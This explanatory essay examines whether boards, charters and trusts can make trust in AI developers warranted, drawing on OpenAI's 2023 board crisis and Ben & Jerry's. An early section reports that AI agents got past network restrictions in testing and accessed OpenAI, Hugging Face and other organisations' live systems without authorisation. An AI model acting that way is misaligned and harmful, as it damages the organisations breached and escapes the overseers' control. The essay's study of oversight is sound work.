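# Can better corporate governance make trust in an AI developer warranted?

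## What it would mean for trust in an AI developer to be warranted

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence. Some of them expect their work to lead to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Corporate governance is the set of rules and offices that determine who runs such a company, including who picks its directors, who can overrule its chief executive and who can inspect its operations. Lawyers developed most of those rules to protect investors from managers. People have only more recently asked whether the same tools could give everyone else good reason to trust an AI developer.

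### Private decisions

The AI company decisions that matter most to outsiders are how to train a model, how to use it internally before release, and whether to release it. Managers and engineers make these decisions in private, and even they can be slow to understand what they are seeing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at OpenAI between May and July 2026 in which AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, got past network restrictions during internal training and testing. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in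 which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' live systems. All of this happened before any release, so a rule covering only releases would not have caught any of it.

Some of these decisions are also irreversible. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back. Even a good investigation afterwards is worth little, so any control over such a decision has to come before the company acts.

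An AI company's leaders have strong reasons to keep up the pace of development, even if they sincerely think it is too fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate from The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, with much of the commitment extending years into the future. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its most capable models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. But neither could make the other slow down. A company that paused alone might lose years of work while its rivals carried on, and the world would be no safer.

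### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people react when they are let down. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it fails, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed, as they might if someone they trusted let them down. Most philosophers since have treated trust as reliance plus something else, though they disagree about what else it requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, someone who trusts accepts being vulnerable to the other party and relies on that party's competence and willingness to do what it is trusted to do. Trust is also usually limited to particular actions. A hospital might reasonably trust an AI developer to keep patient records confidential and have no view on whether it would delay a profitable release.

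Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of whoever receives it. The two often don't match. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed to the investors who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and the parents who refused a safe measles vaccine. Polls of how much people trust a profession measure the attitude, and O'Neill thinks they are nearly useless for deciding whom to believe. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she rejected "more trust" as a goal and proposed aiming for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

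Philosophers use "warranted" in more than one sense. Trust can be well-grounded, meaning that the trusted party really is trustworthy, or justified, meaning that the person trusting has good evidence. The second sense is the useful one for AI developers because outsiders can only act on evidence. Warranted trust is therefore trust supported by good evidence that the trusted party will do what people trust it to do, including when it stands to lose by doing so. Honest companies may find it unfair that, by this definition, outsiders don't have good reason to trust a developer whose leaders fully intend to keep their word but give outsiders no way to tell.

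It makes sense to ask whether a company can be trusted, because companies make promises and decisions, and the decisions may not match the promises. Some people close to the industry regard this talk of trust as a category mistake, since a company consists of executives, staff, directors and investors who want different things. They are partly right, because the person who made a promise may have left by the time it falls due. The promise therefore belongs to the company only if something binds that person's successor to keep it.

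The political theorist Russell Hardin gave the best-known account of why people honor the trust placed in them, which he called trust as encapsulated interest. According to a passage from his 2002 book, reproduced by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, I trust you because you value continuing our relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. This fits an AI developer and its customers fairly well, since a bank that pays for a model can stop paying. It fits the general public badly, because most people whom a dangerous system could harm have no relationship with the developer that they could threaten to end. A large enough disaster would also leave no future relationship for anyone to value.

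Hardin's critics object with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff decently only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves their visible interests but ignores one they can't see. He is reliable up to a point, but nobody who knew his reasons would call him trustworthy. An AI developer would be in much the same position if it looked after every interest its customers could observe but neglected the ones hidden inside its laboratories.

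### Does governance give grounds for trust or replace it?

If trust means accepting vulnerability, then watching and constraining someone should reduce trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, past some threshold, the more you monitor someone, the less you trust them. Hardin gave an extreme case, which Farrell (2004) repeats in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*. If I hold a gun to your head, I can be very sure what you will do, but not because I trust you. Theories of trust differ over how it relates to monitoring, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes. Still, the worry is serious for anyone who proposes governance as a route to trust, because a perfectly supervised AI company would not need to be trusted.

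No such company is likely to exist. Directors meet occasionally, while engineers make decisions every hour, and any arrangement short of total surveillance leaves insiders with discretion. Governance reduces the number of decisions about which outsiders can only hope. It also shifts some of their trust to other people. Someone who no longer has to trust the chief executive to halt a dangerous project has to trust whoever holds the power to halt it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that this regress has no end, since every checker needs a checker. Shifting trust can still be worthwhile if the person now trusted has less to gain from going ahead and outsiders can more easily see what that person does.

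O'Neill's account of accountability explains how governance can make trust warranted and how it can fail to. She argued that systems of accountability create incentives, by exposing and punishing untrustworthy conduct, and produce evidence that less expert people can use to decide where to place their trust. An arrangement may do one without the other. A secret committee with a veto might restrain a company effectively but give the public no reason to believe it. A long safety report that only specialists can follow may inform few people and not restrain anyone. O'Neill's own example was the medical consent form, which protects the hospital from lawsuits but which patients cannot understand. She also observed that public trust had fallen during two or three decades of ever stricter accountability, and suspected that accountability was the wrong remedy. That inference is weaker than it looks,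 because the evidence for the decline comes from polls, which O'Neill herself warned against using to judge trustworthiness. Conduct may have improved while attitudes soured.

### The argument from governance

The case for making trust depend on governance is short enough to set out in steps.

1. Outsiders cannot verify the intentions of the people who run an AI developer, and those intentions, or those people, may change.
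2. The reward for breaking a promise grows with the stakes, so a company will feel most tempted to break the promises that matter most.
3. Trust is warranted only on good evidence that the company will keep its promises when keeping them is costly.
4. Declared intentions are not evidence of that kind, and neither is good conduct from a time when the promises were cheap to keep.
5. So trust is warranted only if some structure would hold the company to its promises, whatever its leaders come to want.

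O'Neill pointed out that untrustworthy people have to hide the fact, which alone makes sincerity hard to judge from outside. But the claim about intentions does not depend on dishonesty, because an AI company could drift far from its mission while everyone in it meant well. Leaders under pressure come to believe what suits them and describe events in a flattering light without noticing. Staff who care less about the mission make decisions that nobody senior reviews, and in a large organisation people lose track of some promises. People who know Anthropic and reject the idea of a conspiracy there have said that things are more likely to go wrong in roughly these ways. If they are right, the case for outside checks gets stronger, since replacing bad leaders with good ones would not help.

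High stakes can increase the reward for keeping a promise as well as for breaking one. A financial auditing firm, for example, sells little except its reputation, and losing that reputation can put it out of business. Trust in firms like that might be warranted without any special governance structure. The same could in principle become true of AI developers, if customers refused to deal with any firm they could not rely on. For now, though, customers buy capability, and they see almost none of the conduct that would show whether a developer keeps its promises. They would also punish a developer only after the harm had occurred, which is too late if the decision that caused it can't be reversed.

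The argument has a second flaw, which makes its conclusion a little too strong. If a company had already given up something very large to keep its word, that would be real evidence that it can be trusted, with or without a governance structure, though the evidence would weaken each year as the sums at stake grow and the people change. The argument also doesn't show that a governance structure would be enough to warrant trust, only that outsiders have little else to rely on.

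### "Untrustworthy" compared with what?

Anthropic has become the usual test case, because it presents itself as the developer that takes safety most seriously. In November 2025 a critic argued at length that the company is untrustworthy. The critic said its leaders had let early backers and recruits believe things that later conduct contradicted, quietly loosened written commitments, and worked against the kind of regulation they had publicly favoured. An Anthropic employee replied that some of the charges were false, and for others accepted the underlying facts but rejected the framing. This section considers the form of the critic's reasoning, and later sections examine the individual charges.

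The critic observed that each episode has an innocent explanation, which employees have probably heard and found convincing. But honest leaders and persuasive leaders who had stopped pursuing the mission would both be expected to give convincing explanations, so these do little to show which kind of leaders a company has. The direction of the changes might be better evidence. If leaders were only learning about a difficult field, the critic argued, their changes of mind should look something like a random walk, sometimes towards more caution and sometimes towards less. If the changes are consistently the commercially convenient ones, that suggests convenience is driving them.

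To see how strong this evidence is, suppose that a company that is honestly learning shifts in the convenient direction half the time, and one that is drifting does so nine times in ten. One convenient shift then favours drift by a factor of 1.8. Six independent ones favour it by 1.8 to the sixth power, about 34, which would persuade most people. But the shifts may not be independent. If all six followed from a single honest change of view, such as concluding that rivals would press ahead regardless, they count as closer to one observation, and the factor falls back towards 1.8. It also matters who chose the six, because a critic who collects only the convenient shifts will find a pattern in any company. The argument is a reason to worry, and to want a full list of changes kept by someone other than the company or its opponents.

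An AI researcher raised a different objection, that "untrustworthy" means very little until somebody says whether the comparison is with other AI developers, companies in general or people in general. A good critic names a standard that an organisation ought to meet and then shows where it fell short. Without a standard, readers cannot distinguish a company that deceives from one whose leaders changed their minds for good reasons, or tell evidence from inference. The researcher's example was the claim that Anthropic is as focused on commerce as OpenAI, which could refer to headcount, computing power or executives' time, and might be true of one of these and false of another.

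The critic answered that a conclusion can be true without being nuanced, and that a system with many parts can still deserve an unqualified description as a whole. He asked for specific factual errors and offered to correct them. He had also conceded from the start that Anthropic's competitors behaved worse, which shows that he was never judging Anthropic against them.

The objection seems right about the word, but the critic can still ask whether the company is trustworthy *enough*. Suppose relying on a promise brings a gain G if the company keeps it and a loss L if the company breaks it. If the company keeps its promise with probability p, relying on it makes sense only if pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L). When the gain and loss are equal, p must exceed 50 percent. When the loss is 99 times the gain, p must exceed 99 percent, and even the most reliable developer in the industry could fall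 well short of that. Someone choosing between two job offers needs to know which developer is more trustworthy, while a legislator deciding whether to leave the whole industry to govern itself needs to know whether developers meet the threshold.

This also explains why people who agree on most of the facts about Anthropic reach opposite conclusions. Those who think a catastrophe is unlikely set L fairly low and find the company's record decent, while those who think one is likely set L so high that no ordinary corporate record could satisfy them.

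### Boards, charters and share classes

Any corporate governance structure is built on company law. A board of directors can hire and dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care. Shareholders normally elect the directors, with one vote for each share. The charter, the founding document that a company files with the state where it incorporates, sets the company's purpose and its classes of shares. Different classes can separate voting power from financial interest. Founders can hold shares with extra votes. A body with no financial interest can hold a share that elects directors and pays nothing, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does, and a nonprofit can keep the power to appoint and remove directors, as OpenAI's does.

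In an ordinary company, all of this serves shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate the problem in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News in 2026. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached their duties.

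Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken a legal form meant to loosen that constraint, the public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) explains that directors of a Delaware PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. This duty does not rank the public benefit above profit, whereas OpenAI's earlier for-profit arm worked under an agreement that put its duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, objected when the company proposed the PBC form in 2025 because he feared the loss of a legally enforceable obligation to put the public's interest above profit.

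A legal duty also needs someone who can enforce it, and Delaware law gives few people that power. Under section 367 of the state's General Corporation Law, only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of a PBC's shares can sue over the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is the smaller amount. At a valuation of $1 trillion, 2 percent comes to $20 billion, so a stock market listing would make thousands more investors eligible to sue. People whom a model harms, or might harm, still could not sue on this ground, and under section 365 directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Even a plaintiff with enough shares would find it hard to win, because directors satisfy the duty if they informed themselves, had no conflicting interest, and chose something that a person of ordinary,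 sound judgment could approve.

A charity is different because state attorneys general can hold it to its purpose. This power gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a say in OpenAI's restructuring. Frazier doubts that such offices still have the resources or the political will to police large companies.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status gives directors wide freedom. Admirers can point out that it lets a board turn down money for the sake of the mission, and critics that it lets the board largely decide what the mission requires. That is hard to measure when a company's leaders believe that building AI quickly is itself a benefit to humanity. There is little experience to go on, because the listed PBCs, which include the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated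 Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

### A test for any arrangement

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control strictly enough for this purpose. Identifiable people must be able to notice a serious problem, contest the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome, and they must answer for failing to use that ability. Warning, auditing, publishing and recommending don't count as control because none of them stops the action. The definition yields four questions which, with a fifth added, form a test that applies equally to a trust, a committee, a regulator or an auditor.

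1. Can identifiable people detect a serious problem?
2. Can they challenge the decision?
3. Can they stop it in time?
4. Do they lose something if they fail to?
5. Does their power survive its use?

To detect problems, overseers need information that the company has not selected for them. At OpenAI, two months passed between the first odd traffic and the audit, which shows that even engineers with full access can fail to recognize a problem in data they can see. A trustee who gets a quarterly briefing will do worse. A challenge counts only if it comes before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the answer. Overseers also need the power to stop work themselves, rather than only request that it stop. Before a rocket launch, for example, each station reports, and a single "no-go" holds the countdown without anyone having to win an argument.

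The condition that designers most easily forget is that guardians must have something to lose. Designers tend to look for guardians with no financial stake, and with good reason, since such people don't profit from a release. But they may also face no consequences for approving a dangerous one. Putting their reputation or a paid position at risk, or making them legally liable, could give them a reason to be careful. Too much of this pressure would push them towards whichever choice is easiest to defend afterwards.

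Rosenbacke and colleagues also set a standard of evidence that applies to all five questions. They treat a power to stop as only a claim until someone has exercised or tested it under independent observation, and they would rather read a company's admission that it has never stopped anything than a description of its process. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more telling than the number of stops, since a high number of stops might reflect either vigilance or sloppy work earlier on. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in the diagnosis. The four also concede that the governance theory they draw on doesn't establish that their own proposals would work. Their definition is still useful because it requires things that outsiders could check.

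Public benefit corporation (PBC) status alone does little to make trust in an AI developer warranted. Shareholders with enough stock to sue see almost nothing of what happens inside a laboratory. They can usually contest a decision only after it has been made, and the litigation may take years, while a release takes a day. Directors risk little if they followed a sensible procedure. The company can also drop its PBC status if the board proposes it and holders of a simple majority of the voting shares approve, unless the charter sets a higher bar.

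That last weakness is the reason for the test's fifth question. A power that looks complete on paper may work only once if the people it restrains can then dismiss its holder, rewrite the rule, or threaten to take the staff and the money elsewhere. Those who hold the power may foresee this and never use it. OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear legal authority over the company's chief executive when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned to the job within days.

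## What happened when boards put a mission above investors

OpenAI's directors had about as much legal power over their chief executive as directors can have. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its directors soon realised that donations would not pay for what they wanted to build, so in 2019 they moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary and sold stakes in it. They capped what investors could earn and kept full control. Microsoft committed up to $13 billion and held 49 percent of the subsidiary but had no seat on the board. The directors chose their own successors and owed their duty to the mission of building safe AI that benefits everyone. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), every investor received a statement that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

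Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, use the term "mission guardians" for people, such as OpenAI's directors, whom investors do not choose and who can override investors for the sake of the mission. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used that power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned to the job within days.

### Five days in November 2023

Three of the board's six members that month worked at OpenAI: Altman, the board's chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. Several directors had recently left. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony of October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had considered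 removing Altman for at least a year. He had been waiting for a change in the board that would leave a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam".

At noon on Friday, November 17, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. Brockman, who was not on the call, resigned in protest. Microsoft heard about the dismissal only minutes before the public did. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, gave no examples, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive.

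OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would not survive without Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the directors could not have a duty to let it die. One director, identified in Sutskever's deposition as Toner, answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case. That weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

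On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the company had been prepared to do more. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire the two men and a large part of OpenAI's staff.

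On Monday 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier. On Wednesday the board gave in. Altman became chief executive again, every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

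The directors still had every legal power on Wednesday that they had held on Friday. No court had ruled against them, and no shareholder had outvoted them. But if they had kept using those powers, almost everyone would have left the company.

### What the directors knew

The directors' case against Altman was mostly about honesty. They had learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards, and Altman had clashed with Toner over a paper she co-wrote that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. The directors' main written evidence was a 52-page memo that Sutskever compiled at the outside directors' request. On its first page, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Most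 or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

Sutskever checked very little of this. The memo repeated a story about why Altman had left his previous job, which Murati had heard from another executive, and Sutskever never asked that executive about it. The allegation most closely related to safety was about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go before the internal board that reviewed models before release. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. The memo listed several people the directors might interview. Sutskever could not recall any discussion of interviewing them, and when a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

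Some of the main accusation has still held up well. At the 2026 trial of Musk's case, Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI, according to 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station's news site. Both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, but evidently not because they thought the complaints were invented.

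The trial also showed how little support the board had lined up. Fortune (2026) describes texts in which Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Within three days, the board had lost the support of Murati, its main source of evidence and its choice for interim chief executive. Nadella testified that the directors never gave him an adequate explanation, and he called their handling "amateur city", People Matters reported. McCauley said in a videotaped deposition that Nadella had seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, while he denied having demanded it. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, noted in its account of his testimony that Microsoft had offered a job to everyone at OpenAI. He had no need to demand anything after that offer, so the difference probably mattered little.

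### Bad directors or a bad structure?

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist*, under the headline "AI firms mustn't govern themselves", that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI's structure would let the company regulate itself. They had come to believe that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they argued that governments must provide the oversight. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as part of the settlement, rejected Toner and McCauley's account of events in the same magazine.

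The opposing view is that the structure was sound enough but the people in it botched the job. Much of the evidence for this comes from Sutskever, who testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced", and that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. Taylor and Summers, who were new directors, also hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the firm had found the old board acted within its discretion, but in a hurry and without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or hearing Altman's side. It also reported that a breakdown of trust, rather than worries about product safety, had caused the dismissal. OpenAI never published the full report, and the new directors who commissioned it had an obvious interest in calm, but Sutskever's testimony supports the finding that the board acted in haste.

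A better-prepared board would surely have done better. It could have interviewed the people named in the memo, published two or three documented examples, and found out before Friday whether Murati would stand by the decision. Staff might have split if they had heard a convincing reason. But the process was bad partly because of the governance structure. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". Directors who have to hide an inquiry from the man they supervise can hardly interview a dozen of his subordinates. They had no investigators of their own and depended on insiders for evidence.

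One episode can't show how a careful board would have fared against the same letter and the same job offers. But the two readings support much the same conclusion for someone deciding whether to trust the company, because an arrangement offers the public little protection if it works only when part-time directors handle a fight this hard without a mistake.

Fried and Reiter go further and say that dismissing Altman may have left OpenAI less safe. Their evidence is that most of the directors who dismissed him lost their seats, and that Murati and Sutskever, whom they describe as among the most safety-minded researchers, later left to start rival companies. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Sutskever, who left in May 2024, testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Jan Leike's departure the same month is better evidence, because he had helped lead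 OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Even so, nobody knows who would have stayed if the board had not dismissed Altman.

### Amoral drift and superstakeholders

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how listed companies with good intentions tend to abandon them, a process they call amoral drift. Suppose a company refuses to pollute and its shares trade at $100. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. Someone with 100 shares gains $1,000 by accepting. She might refuse if her decision settled the matter, but with millions of shares it almost certainly won't, so she doesn't feel responsible for the outcome. The other shareholders reason the same way. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and start polluting before anyone bids. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and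 Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise share value.

The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, for example by giving it to a board they cannot vote out, like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI had done almost exactly that. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, argues that this remedy defends against the wrong people. A young private company has no crowd of anonymous shareholders and no hostile bidders, but it does have "superstakeholders", the chapter's word for staff and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whom the company cannot do without. Engineers can stop the work and a supplier can switch off the computers, which gives them more leverage than a discontented shareholder who can only complain or sell.

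OpenAI depended on staff who held equity and on Microsoft for computing power. Startups usually lack the cash to pay scarce engineers what they could earn elsewhere, so they pay them partly in equity. During the crisis over Altman's dismissal, outside investors were backing out of buying equity from OpenAI's staff and considering marking the equity down to zero. In February 2024, staff were able to sell some of their equity to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's investment was thought to consist largely of credits for its own cloud computing. A few months before his dismissal, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

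This explains well why the board's legal power had so little effect. It explains less convincingly why 700 people signed a letter, and the chapter's account of that is openly speculative. The equity gave them a motive, but they may also have liked Altman, resented a board that would not explain itself, or signed because everyone around them was signing. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity that weekend, and he signed too. The motive matters for anyone designing a better arrangement. If money drove the revolt, a company could pay its staff differently. But that would accomplish little if staff won because they could all leave together for Microsoft, since its offer would have worked just as well on people who owned no shares.

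The chapter also suggests that the nonprofit structure made things worse by keeping directors too far from the business to foresee how staff and Microsoft would react. That may be true of Toner and McCauley, but Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked among these people and misjudged their reaction just as badly.

### Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2025

Fried and Reiter count only one company that had tried guardians of this kind before, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded it in Vermont in 1978 and ran it with progressive causes in mind. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever agreed that it would appoint the chief executive and control money and operations, while an independent board would look after the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand.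 Nine of the board's eleven seats went to directors whom only those nine could elect or remove.

For about twenty years the two sides kept their disputes private. The board says that in 2008 it objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever backed down. If so, this is the clearest case in Fried and Reiter's paper of guardians changing a business decision for the sake of the mission, though the paper covers it in only a few lines.

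The Ben & Jerry's board broke openly with Unilever over Israel. In 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, resolved to end sales in Israeli settlements in the territories that Israel has occupied since 1967. Israeli law forbids sellers from refusing customers because of where they live, so the local licensee, Avi Zinger, could hardly stop selling in the settlements and continue selling in Israel. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a statement that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board had not agreed to that statement and told NBC News so the same day.

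At least six American states then told their pension funds to sell their Unilever shares, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of them. The activist investor Nelson Peltz bought into Unilever and joined its board. Zinger, whose licence was about to expire, had sued Unilever, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the permanent right to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. He now owned the business there, although the Ben & Jerry's board had set out to end those sales.

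The Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever in 2022, settled, and sued again in 2024. At the end of 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed the bylaws of Ben & Jerry's so that no independent director could serve more than nine years. The limit counted years already served, so it disqualified Mittal and two others. The rest resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court to let them challenge these changes.

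Estimates of what this cost Unilever deserve some suspicion. Fried and Reiter write that the company lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever published disappointing results the same month, and a press report that Fried and Reiter cite links the drop to commodity prices. They also count the resignation of Unilever's chief executive among the consequences, although another headline in their footnotes ties it to his failed attempt to buy part of the drugmaker GSK. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

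### Can guardians do too much?

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because founders, investors and staff will pressure them every day and the public they are supposed to protect will not. Fried and Reiter accept this but warn that guardians may also do too much. Guardians answer to nobody, and a mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to write a contract that rewards them for achieving it. They may therefore act on their own convictions and get into a fight that hurts investors and also sets back the mission as the guardians themselves understand it. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble" and say it happened at both companies where investors could not remove the guardians. They doubt that ordinary directors, who answer to people with money at risk, would have caused either disaster.

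Fried and Reiter also say that harm to investors would not count as failure if the guardians had advanced the mission, since the arrangement would then have worked as intended. By that standard, the problem in both cases was that the guardians lost, because others controlled what the business needed to run. Unilever controlled the money, the managers and enough of the trademark rights to give Zinger his business over the board's objections, and at OpenAI the staff could leave. Fried and Reiter use these events to show that guardians did too much, but the events are also evidence that guardians had too little power. Their warning is still a good one, because guardians who can start a fight but can't win it may leave things worse than if they had no power. One could respond by giving guardians less power or by giving them power that others can't override, and these two cases don't show which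 is better.

Fried and Reiter lean towards giving guardians less protection from investors, and think future companies will copy Anthropic, where a large majority of shareholder votes can end the guardians' role. They acknowledge that this makes guardians more likely to do too little. They focus mainly on investors, and say in a footnote that they do not know whether guardians whom investors cannot remove are good for society in OpenAI's case. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would achieve much, because rivals without them would take on any profitable project the guardians stopped.

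The evidence is thin. Fried and Reiter know of three companies that fit their definition, and investors at one of them, Anthropic, can remove the guardians. The arrangements at the other two, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, both failed. But even if such arrangements failed only 22 percent of the time, two attempts would both fail about one time in twenty. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its public break and OpenAI about four, which makes two breakdowns in 25 years of operation, or about one every twelve years. That rate is bad, but less damning than a failure rate of 100 percent. The two boards also had very different powers, and OpenAI's may have failed because it was inexperienced.

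Fried told Gioino in an interview that governance has to work for successors whom nobody can foresee, which seems the strongest part of his case. Unilever had no reason in 2000 to expect a dispute over the West Bank. In the short run, he and Reiter expect nothing so dramatic from OpenAI's present directors, who kept control of the company through its restructuring in 2025. One of their reasons is that engineers could take a cancelled project to another firm. If that deters the directors from acting, the staff revolt of 2023 is still limiting what the board can do, and the likelier failure at OpenAI is now the one that most critics originally expected.

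### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk prove less than they seem to

Charitable bodies have controlled large, successful companies for decades, which seems encouraging for OpenAI. The Hershey Trust holds roughly 80 percent of the votes at the American chocolate maker and picks all of its directors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors of the Danish drugmaker. The people in charge of each body choose their own successors, much as they do at OpenAI.

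Fried and Reiter think Hershey and Novo Nordisk only superficially resemble an AI company whose board has a safety mission. The Hershey Trust exists to fund a school from Hershey's profits, so trustees who let the company sacrifice those profits for some other cause would breach their duty. Three of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four objectives are to support research, hospital work and charitable purposes, all of which need a steady flow of dividends. The fourth is to give the company a stable base, which the foundation does just by keeping control. Other shareholders want profits too, so they seldom come into serious conflict with the trust or the foundation. A board whose mission is to make AI safe may have to stop something profitable, which would advance the mission at the investors' expense. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia are no better as precedents, because they have missions but no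 outside investors.

The argument is persuasive about conflict, but Hershey and Novo Nordisk show that directors who appoint one another can oversee a huge business for generations without wrecking it. The self-appointment that Fried and Reiter criticize therefore cannot be enough to cause a meltdown. A meltdown seems to also require a mission that costs investors money, and any mission that would restrain an AI developer when it matters will cost them money.

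### DeepMind and xAI

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sold it to Google in 2014 and then spent years trying to regain some independence. Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that its leaders had sought a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. It owned the laboratory and had been covering its heavy losses, so the founders had little to bargain with except the threat of leaving. The founders of Ben & Jerry's did better because their side got an independent board written into the merger agreement while Unilever still needed their company's consent. Google has since combined DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The merged unit answers to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation in which Google's two founders hold most of the votes, and no outside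 guardian can overrule them.

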